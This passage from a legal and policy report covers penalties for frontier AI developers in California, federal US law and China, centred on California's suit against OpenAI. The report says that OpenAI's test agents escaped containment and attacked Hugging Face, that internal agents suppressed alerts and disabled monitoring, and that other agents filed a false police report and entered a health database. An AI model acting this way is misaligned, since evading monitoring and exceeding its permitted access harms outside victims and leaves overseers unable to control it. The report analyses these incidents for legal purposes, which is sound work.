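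For deception, though, the Unfair Competition Law can lead to larger penalties than SB 53. Under SB 53, one false statement on a website is most naturally one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million however many people read it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts have counted violations by the number of copies or recipients. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a companion law on false advertising, and the count included individual brochures and instruction leaflets.

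The penalty in the bottom row of the table is arithmetically plausible because OpenAI's safety claims reached a large audience, but a court is very unlikely to impose it. The judge has to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful and what the defendant can afford, and the constitution forbids excessive fines. The state would also need evidence of who received which statement. A blog post about test environments that a few thousand specialists read is much weaker evidence than a leaflet packed with a medical device.

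### OpenAI's response and its best defences

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

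The complaint about being singled out is a weak legal defence, since a prosecutor can generally start with one company. Bonta may also pursue others. On the day he served the subpoena, he said his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026). Industry practice could still help OpenAI's defence. The evaluation nonprofit METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If such weak monitoring is the industry standard, OpenAI can argue that its conduct was reasonable, but a judge could equally conclude that the whole industry is careless.

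OpenAI has a stronger argument about the purpose of the test. Developers have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and a ruling that treated this as unfair in itself would penalize the kind of testing that the EU requires and SB 53 encourages. The state's best answer is to focus on containment instead of the model's safeguards, since OpenAI could have run the same test with no route to the internet and with people watching the logs.

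OpenAI can argue against the deception claim that its promises of robust monitoring were general statements of intent, which courts often decline to treat as factual claims. The state's case on deception will be strongest where OpenAI described a specific safeguard that did not exist. OpenAI can also point out that it warned about dangerous models for years, but the more clearly it warned the public, the easier it is for Bonta to prove that the company foresaw the attack.

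OpenAI could also argue that the legislature has already decided how to regulate frontier developers. Lawmakers wrote SB 53 narrowly, and Bonta is asking a judge to impose duties they left out. California's Supreme Court held in 1999 that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another statute clearly permits. But the court added that a legislature's failure to ban something is not permission. SB 53 does not say that a developer may let its agents attack other companies, so this defence probably won't block the claim entirely. It may still make a judge reluctant to write detailed testing rules.

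Finally, OpenAI can argue that an injunction is unnecessary because it has fixed the problem. In August it reported that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Bonta's reply relies on OpenAI's later disclosures. In early October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosures make it difficult to argue that the danger is over.

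### Other states and private plaintiffs

Press reports suggest California was the first state to announce a lawsuit over the attack, but other states had already acted. In August, fifteen attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve all material relating to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter imposes no penalty, but if a company destroys evidence after receiving one, a judge is likely to hold that against it. Alabama went further that month by issuing a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

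At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over different conduct, the harm they say ChatGPT does to its users. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, is the closest to California's in its legal theory. It includes a public nuisance claim and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Unlike California's suit, it also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Florida's case could produce an early ruling on whether nuisance law applies to AI. But the case concerns a product that people used, so the ruling would leave open how the law treats a model in testing.

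Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents. In one, an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. In another, agents gained access to an Australian government health database.

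The groups ask only for an injunction, because private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law. Unlike Bonta, they must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the staff time an advocacy group spends responding to a practice can sometimes count as such a loss, and the groups will probably need that ruling. Their suit is much broader than the state's, since they argue that the five companies have no reliable way to control their models and must be stopped. A judge is more likely to order better test environments than to halt the industry.

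### General law as a backstop for testing duties

Bonta's suit uses the Unfair Competition Law, which, unlike SB 53, applies to companies of any size, has no list of reportable incidents and lets a judge order changes to conduct. Its text doesn't limit it to released products, so the state can try to apply it to an unreleased model. The European Commission is also struggling with whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

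Enforcing a testing duty this way depends on luck, though. Bonta had a case because agents attacked a company that noticed, and OpenAI then disclosed the attack. If a developer skipped a test it had never promised to run, and harmed nobody, the state would have no misleading statement or victim to base a case on, and might never find out. The EU's rules would still cover that developer.

The suit may also lead developers to say less. Much of the deception claim rests on voluntary promises about safety, and the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI's own answers. A cautious company might respond by publishing vaguer promises and keeping poorer records of its failures. SB 53 limits this response by requiring large developers to publish a framework, and the Unfair Competition Law penalizes misleading statements, so in this respect the two laws work better together than either would alone.

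All of this assumes that the courts accept the state's theories. No judge has yet decided whether an internal experiment counts as a business practice, whether the risk of future attacks is enough for a public nuisance, or how to count violations when thousands of software agents act. OpenAI can ask for an early dismissal, and the judge ruling on that request would consider the first two questions while assuming that Bonta's factual allegations are true. The court would count violations only at the end of a trial. The parties may well settle before then, and a settlement could bind OpenAI to specific testing practices without establishing what the law requires of other developers.

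## Federal action that could replace or block state penalties

Congress could end the state penalties by passing a law that overrides them, and a federal court could block them if they violate the Constitution or conflict with existing federal law. Neither had happened by early December 2026, though President Trump has pushed for both congressional override and court action since December 2025. California's SB 53 remains in force, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Senators have proposed federal penalties that could quickly exceed the states' maximums.

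### How pre-emption works

Pre-emption is the rule that valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly by listing the kinds that no longer apply. Courts can also infer pre-emption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if federal rules cover a field so thoroughly that they leave no room for state law.

A federal statute could block state penalties without mentioning them. If it displaced the duty to follow a frontier AI framework, a state attorney general could no longer sue a developer for departing from one. The effect would depend heavily on the wording. A ban on state laws about AI development would block most of SB 53, but it might spare California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is using against OpenAI and which applies to all kinds of businesses. Congress would also need to decide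 whether states could still penalise earlier violations.

Congress could instead set a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. The state penalties would then mostly survive.

### The December 2025 executive order

A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025, argues that no agency can erase state AI laws either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That claim is slightly too broad, because a valid federal regulation can override state law, but no statute clearly gives an agency that authority over frontier testing.

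Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 relies on lawsuits, funding and agency proceedings to counter state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal money, including leftover broadband grants. That could pressure a state to change a law even if the law is valid.

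The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. This provision is the closest in the order to SB 53, which is mostly a disclosure law. But the commission regulates communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and it would struggle to show that this authority covers a developer's tests for biological weapons risks.

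Finally, the order called for a legislative proposal. The White House (2026) has since published a National Policy Framework for AI, which has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, led a group of senators in introducing a bill to repeal the order, according to his office.

### Challenges in court

There seem to be no reports of a lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026. The main court fight over state AI laws has been about Colorado, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it would probably settle little about testing duties.

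The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce, since a developer can hardly run one testing programme for California and another for Texas. The Supreme Court made this argument harder in 2023 when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

A developer would have a better argument under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 also makes companies publish documents on a contested subject. California would answer that courts give states more room to require factual disclosures, and that whether a company ran a test is a fact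 about its product. That answer seems right for test results but is less convincing for a framework, in which the developer has to explain how it judges catastrophic risk.

The largest developers also have political reasons not to sue. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to extend it.

### Pre-emption bills in Congress

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

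According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the draft would override state laws on AI development but leave states their authority over deployment and use. SB 53 covers both development and deployment. Its framework applies largely to testing before release, which is development, while its transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new model. California might be able to keep the report requirement, but without the framework it would lose its main basis for penalising a developer that skips a test.

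The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", whereas California's SB 53 lets each developer decide how much mitigation is enough. In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment.

Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. California cannot block a model under SB 53, so if the draft overrode the state's penalties, a stronger federal remedy would replace them. A few days earlier, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators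 from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week.

Congress has little time left to pass any of these bills, which will otherwise lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow. Trump could still veto a bill that left the state laws in place, so Congress may have to pre-empt them to get his signature.

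### The White House safety accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies committed to controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

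"Morally binding" is an accurate description of the accord, because a company that breaks it faces no fine or other legal penalty under it. The White House could criticise the company or become harder to deal with, but the company could lawfully carry on. The accord also does not pre-empt state law, because a voluntary agreement is not federal law. A company that complies with the accord must still comply with SB 53.

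The accord could have indirect legal consequences. If a company tells customers that independent auditors check its models and no auditor has done so, it may be breaking federal and state laws against deception. Much depends on how specific its promise was. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the companies would have to make the commitments "more specific". More specific promises would be more useful to the public and easier to enforce in court.

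Duball also relays a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version of the commitments before the companies met Trump. The companies therefore helped write the rules and agreed to police themselves.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It opened the inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The agency was expected to demand information within weeks (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). The inquiry also covers the evaluation nonprofit METR, so the agency may be interested in outside testers' findings as well as developers' reports.

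No federal statute requires the kind of testing that the EU requires, so the FTC must rely on its general power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An agent that escapes a test and steals customer data might meet the definition of unfairness. If it only damaged another company's servers, the agency would find it harder to show harm to consumers.

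The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays an ABC News report that such investigations can result in civil penalties. However, the FTC generally cannot obtain a penalty for a first violation of the general ban. It usually starts with an order, often negotiated, that forbids the conduct and may require outside assessments for up to 20 years. A company that breaks the order can owe up to $53,088 per violation, at the rate set in 2025, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. At that rate, penalties for a single continuing failure would exceed SB 53's $1 million cap on the nineteenth day.

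Facebook paid no fine when it accepted an FTC privacy order in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. An FTC order requiring a frontier developer to keep its testing promises could work the same way, and it would add to state penalties without removing them. But the inquiry may never lead to such an order, because it is taking place under an administration that prefers self-regulation.

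A bill backed by some senators would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Congress often treats a breach of such a law as a breach of an FTC rule, which allows penalties for a first violation.

### The Schatz–Warner bill and daily penalties

Schatz and Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026, according to Mills. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

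Mills reports civil penalties of up to $250,000 "per violation, per day", but elsewhere in the same article gives the figure as $250,000 per day. The difference matters when a developer breaks several rules at once. For a single violation, the maximum total penalty would reach SB 53's $1 million cap on the fourth day and New York's $3 million cap for repeat violations on the twelfth. If a developer skipped three required tests and each counted separately, the maximum would be $750,000 a day, and the total would pass California's cap for a single violation on the second day.

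Two other Senate bills would also impose daily penalties. Warner's July 2026 Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release. A developer that didn't comply would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Republican Josh Hawley's September 2025 bill would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment and fine them at least $1 million a day for violations, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

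| Bill | Daily penalty | Day it reaches $1 million | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | At least $100,000 | Tenth at the latest | At least $9 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 per violation | Fourth at the earliest | Up to $22.5 million per violation |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | At least $1 million | First | At least $90 million |

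The Schatz–Warner figure is a maximum and the other two are minimums. Under a rule of "up to $250,000", a developer might owe $5,000 a day for a minor breach, and the total might never reach $1 million. Under Warner's July bill, a judge could not set a penalty below $100,000 a day.

Daily penalties work best against a failure that the developer can end, such as withholding a model or refusing to run a test. The same is true of periodic payments, which the EU's AI Act lacks for breaches of the testing duty. Daily penalties are less suited to a completed act, such as making one false statement to a regulator, because a court has to decide whether the violation ended that day or continued until the developer corrected the statement.

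### One federal regime or state enforcement

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework must be a single pre-emptive statute because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". That patchwork has grown to include a frontier AI law in Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and a further California law under which independent organisations will assess new frontier models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

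The burden of differing state rules on frontier testing is easy to overstate. New York copied most of California's requirements, and a company with more than $500 million in revenue can manage two reporting deadlines. The better argument for a federal regime is that federal agencies have classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that states lack, and Congress could give them power to keep a dangerous model off the market nationwide, which no state can do.

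The main argument for state enforcement is that a federal regulator may not act. If Congress removed the state penalties and the responsible agency lacked staff or political support, a developer could break its testing promises without any US penalty. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and California sued OpenAI while the White House was relying on a voluntary accord. In September a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and minimum federal rules that states could exceed.

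Whether pre-emption would weaken enforcement depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal power to block unsafe models could justify giving up state penalties capped at $1 million, but disclosure rules that nobody enforces would not justify giving them up for three years.

Congress could also set uniform rules and let states help enforce them. The federal law on children's online privacy overrides inconsistent state rules but lets state attorneys general sue companies that break the federal ones. A frontier AI law built on that model would give developers one set of testing duties, which California or New York could still enforce if federal regulators did not.

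## China: administrative sanctions, removal and suspension of services

China's regulators don't need a court's permission to suspend an AI service, have app stores remove it, or withhold the filing it needs to operate. No Chinese law sets a large fine specifically for failing to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but a developer can be fined heavily for mishandling personal data or letting banned content spread.

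### Filing as a condition of doing business

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室) is the lead regulator. Article 17 of its Interim Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), requires a security assessment and a filing.

In practice, the filing works much more like a licence than a notification. The provider sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, the national CAC has the final say, and companies generally wait for the result before opening a service to the public. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 extends to generative AI, formally require only a notification, which a provider can file up to ten working days after launch. The police ministry's cybersecurity bureau calls filing an "entry procedure" and warns that it does not prove a model safe, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026).

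By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, 133 of them in the previous two months (孙, 2026, *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*). Another 955 applications had gone through the lighter registration that local offices offer to companies building on a model already on file.

The assessment tests the model's answers against set pass marks. A 2024 technical document from the standards committee TC260, which a later national standard builds on, asks the provider to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The provider draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, personal rights and accuracy, so a model could get full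 marks and still be able to help someone carry out a cyberattack.

It is unclear how strictly regulators hold companies to the national standard. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, casts doubt on whether the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, given the "cutthroat competition" and rapid release of new models in China.

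Withholding a filing is the main sanction because it keeps the developer out of its home market and has no maximum. Unlike a fine, it doesn't require the CAC to prove a violation. The CAC can ask for more tests or take longer to decide. If a service would earn 100 million yuan a month, a three-month delay costs its developer 300 million yuan in revenue, 30 times the highest fixed fine in the Cybersecurity Law.

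A developer that launches without filing also has trouble reaching users. Huawei's app store now checks specifically whether generative AI services have filed, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report on the CAC's enforcement campaign. The store can reject an app without any action by the regulator.

The filing rule has a large gap, however. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This plainly excludes a model that is still in the laboratory, whereas the European Commission and AI developers disagree about whether the EU's testing duty covers such a model. The Measures also define a provider by the service it offers, including through an API, and do not mention publishing a model's weights. A developer that only released weights for download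 could argue that it provides no service, though most leading Chinese developers also run public chatbots and so need to file anyway.

If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have it blocked by technical means.

### The penalty clause of the Interim Measures

Article 21 of the Interim Measures, which sets no fine of its own, first refers regulators to other laws, naming the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. If one of them covers the violation, its penalties apply.

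Under Article 21, where no law or State Council regulation covers the violation, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses to comply or the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The article does not define "serious" or limit how long a suspension can last.

The harsher draft of April 2023 included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and let regulators permanently terminate a service. The final text dropped both. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains this as an attempt to balance technological development against regulation. Dropping the fine made little difference, since 100,000 yuan is negligible for any serious AI company. The amount was low because Chinese ministries can generally create only small fines in their own rules, and larger ones need a law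 or a State Council regulation. Dropping the power to terminate a service mattered more, although regulators can still close a website or app under the Cybersecurity Law in some cases.

Regulators also have a broad right to information. Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how staff labelled it and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give "necessary" technical and data support. The article doesn't list model weights or internal test results, but an inspector could easily describe either as necessary. A provider that refused would risk at least a suspension under Article 21.

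Under China's general law on administrative penalties, a company has the right to defend itself before a penalty is imposed, and it can sue afterwards. The penalty usually takes effect while the court case continues, as with a European Commission decision to have a model withdrawn.

### Fines under the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws

The highest fixed fine in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is 10 million yuan, or about $1.43 million. A few other fines are multiples of a company's illegal gains or of a purchase price, so they can be larger. Whether an AI developer could face the 10 million yuan fine depends on what it did.

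Under Article 61, the penalty for weak network security starts with a warning and an optional fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The maximum fine rises to 500,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem or causes harm, to 2 million yuan for severe consequences such as a large data leak, and to 10 million yuan for exceptionally severe consequences such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

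Library of Congress' *China* (2026) applies the 10 million yuan maximum only to operators of critical infrastructure, with a 2 million yuan limit for everyone else. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads it the same way. But in CSET's translation, the sentence setting the maximum covers the acts in both preceding paragraphs, the first of which deals with ordinary network operators. Under that wording, an AI company whose failure crippled a power grid could owe 10 million yuan even if it didn't run the grid. The narrower reading probably gives the right limit in most cases, since an ordinary company will rarely cause that kind of damage.

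Article 69 penalises operators that fail to stop or delete banned content, keep records of it or report it. The fine can reach 2 million yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious, and 10 million yuan if the impact is exceptionally severe. The maximum before the amendment was 500,000 yuan. In the most serious cases, regulators must also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke a licence. Article 61, on network security, doesn't provide for any of those orders, so regulators can shut a company down for letting banned content spread but not, under that article, for a massive data leak.

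The Data Security Law sets similar fines. Regulators can fine a company up to 2 million yuan if it neglects its duty to protect data and refuses to correct the failure or causes a large leak, and up to 10 million yuan if it breaks the rules on "core" data and so endangers national security.

Only the Personal Information Protection Law ties a fine to turnover. In serious cases the maximum is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The percentage gives the larger figure when turnover exceeds 1 billion yuan. For a company with a turnover of 100 billion yuan, it gives 5 billion, which is 500 times the highest fixed fine in the Cybersecurity Law. The EU's AI Act specifies whether the higher figure applies and whether foreign turnover counts, but the Chinese law doesn't. The Didi case shows that the CAC is willing to fine a company far more than 50 million yuan.

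| Violation | Highest fine on the company | Highest fine on a responsible individual |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to file a public AI service, or filing false material | 100,000 yuan | None specified |
| Weak network security that leads to a large data leak | 2 million yuan | 200,000 yuan |
| Letting banned content spread, in the gravest cases | 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Serious misuse of personal information | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | 1 million yuan |

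The first row comes from the 2022 algorithm rules, which also let the CAC cancel a filing if the provider hid facts or submitted false material to obtain it. Cancellation would hurt a developer far more than the fine.

### What a failure in testing could cost

If a developer opened a chatbot to the public without any security assessment, regulators could suspend the chatbot until it passed one. The developer would also owe at most 100,000 yuan for failing to file. None of the fines in the Cybersecurity Law covers the missing assessment itself.

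If a developer invented its test results, the CAC could cancel the filing. The EU could fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the same conduct, but the product might stay on the market.

The hardest case for Chinese regulators is a developer whose model passes the assessment but turns out, after release, to be good at designing pathogens. The assessment doesn't cover that ability, so the developer broke no filing rule. Regulators might turn to Article 62 of the Cybersecurity Law, which punishes companies that don't promptly fix "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in their products. Fines normally go up to 500,000 yuan, and higher if the consequences are severe. But the law's drafters were plainly thinking of software flaws, and a model that answers a biology question correctly has no flaw in that sense. The article also punishes slow responses to known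 risks, so a developer that never looked for the risk might be less exposed to penalties than one that found it and delayed acting.

Under Article 63, a company that sells key network equipment or specialised security products, such as routers and firewalls, without the required certification or testing loses its illegal gains. If those gains are at least 100,000 yuan, it also owes a fine of one to five times the amount. A company that earned 200 million yuan from an untested product could therefore lose that sum and owe up to another 1 billion yuan. If China extended the rule to frontier models, it would have one of the strongest penalties anywhere for skipping a test.

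An escape like the one at OpenAI might fall under Article 66, which punishes activities that endanger cybersecurity. Authorities can fine a company between 100,000 and 1 million yuan and confiscate its illegal gains. The article leaves open whether a company can defend itself by showing that it did not intend the intrusion. The amended law also applies abroad. If a foreign developer's AI agents severely damaged Chinese networks, Article 77 would let the police ministry freeze the developer's assets in China.

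### Penalties for individuals

Chinese regulators can fine both the company and the managers and employees directly responsible for a violation. The EU's fines for model providers and the penalties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies.

The highest fine for an individual is 1 million yuan, or about $143,000, under both the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. In serious cases, the Personal Information Protection Law also lets regulators bar someone for a period from serving as a director, senior manager or data protection officer. Under Article 66 of the Cybersecurity Law, police can detain people for up to 15 days for endangering cybersecurity. Anyone who receives a public-order penalty for such conduct is barred from working in cybersecurity management or key network operations for five years, and anyone who receives a criminal penalty is barred for life.

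These personal penalties probably deter violations more than the fixed fines on companies do. A fine of 10 million yuan is trivial for a company like ByteDance, but few managers would risk their career and much of a year's pay to release a model a week earlier. The personal penalties could also make employees less willing to put problems in writing. An engineer who reports a failed test creates a record that their superiors knew about it, and China's AI rules have no equivalent of the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

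### Summonses, campaigns and local penalties

Most enforcement starts with a summons. Under Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, authorities at provincial level or above can summon a company's legal representative or head when its network poses a significant risk or has had a security incident. The company must then fix the problem. In 2024 the CAC and its local offices summoned about 11,000 websites and platforms of all kinds, warned or fined about 4,000, and ordered nearly 600 to suspend functions or updates. A summons is a serious warning, but it usually doesn't lead to a suspension.

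The CAC also runs campaigns lasting several months, in which local offices pursue a list of problems and the CAC publishes totals. In the first phase of its 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The 2026 campaign began in April, and the first problem on its list was failure to file or register a model. By early July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhuanet. They also took down nine open datasets.

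The CAC doesn't break down the 14,000. "Dealt with" can mean anything from an order to fix a label to removal, so the number of products that regulators removed for lack of a filing is unknown. The total is more than six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by the end of October, so most of the targets were probably small apps and individual chatbot characters, and very few can have been frontier models.

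The second phase focused on content, targeting false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. By early September the authorities had removed 5.61 million items, acted against 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Providers that refused to correct their services faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure, as set out in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

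Local cases follow the same pattern. Chongqing regulators penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) describes a case in Beijing, where the authorities warned and fined a company whose app secretly collected data about what else users had installed and demanded unnecessary access to storage when they uploaded AI avatars. That case involved an AI product, but the violations concerned privacy.

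During 2026 the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau organised its own inspections of models and services that had already been filed or registered. It found that most operators still put their protective resources into making the model say fewer wrong things, and lacked verifiable control over outputs and data. The bureau also warned that if a company can't prove it carried out its written safety rules, inspectors may treat those rules as evidence of mismanagement. California's law also penalises a developer that ignores its own framework, but there the attorney general has to show that the developer did so, rather than the developer having to prove that it complied.

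### The Didi fine

The case of Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, shows how severely the state can restrict a company's services. Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the main app. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023, about 18 months later.

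In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, then about $1.2 billion, for violating the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws. The fine was about 4.6% of Didi's 2021 revenue, close to the 5% maximum. The CAC said Didi had unlawfully processed about 64.7 billion pieces of personal information, including facial recognition data and passengers' screenshots. It also fined the chief executive and the president 1 million yuan each, the legal maximum for an individual.

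The CAC dated the violations back to 2015, although the Personal Information Protection Law took effect only in November 2021, after the investigation had begun. Because the CAC treated the conduct as continuing, it applied the law's 5% cap to a case mostly about earlier years. Didi publicly accepted the decision instead of contesting it in court.

For an AI developer, the order of events in the Didi case matters as much as the size of the fine. The CAC cut off Didi's growth within days and took a year to decide on the fine. The case shows that the state will accept heavy losses at a leading technology company when it believes national security is at stake. It is weak evidence about testing, though, because it concerned personal data and came right after a foreign listing that had alarmed the authorities. A skipped biosecurity test might not alarm officials as much.

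### Content and dangerous capabilities

Chinese officials take dangerous capabilities seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at Anthropic warn about. Wagner and Lindblad write in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the CAC flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks in September 2026.

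No rule of 2026 appears to penalize a failure to test for them. The amended Cybersecurity Law comes closest, because its new Article 20 commits the state to stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision of AI. But each fine in the law applies to violations of specific articles, and Article 20 is not among them. The article also puts its duties on the state, so a developer can hardly violate it.

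The other documents are guidance or plans. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models. The standards committee TC260, which issued the framework, has no power to create fines. A major standards body has also mapped 11 threats from AI agents and proposed eight new standards, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a safety benchmark the government is building for large models, which addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

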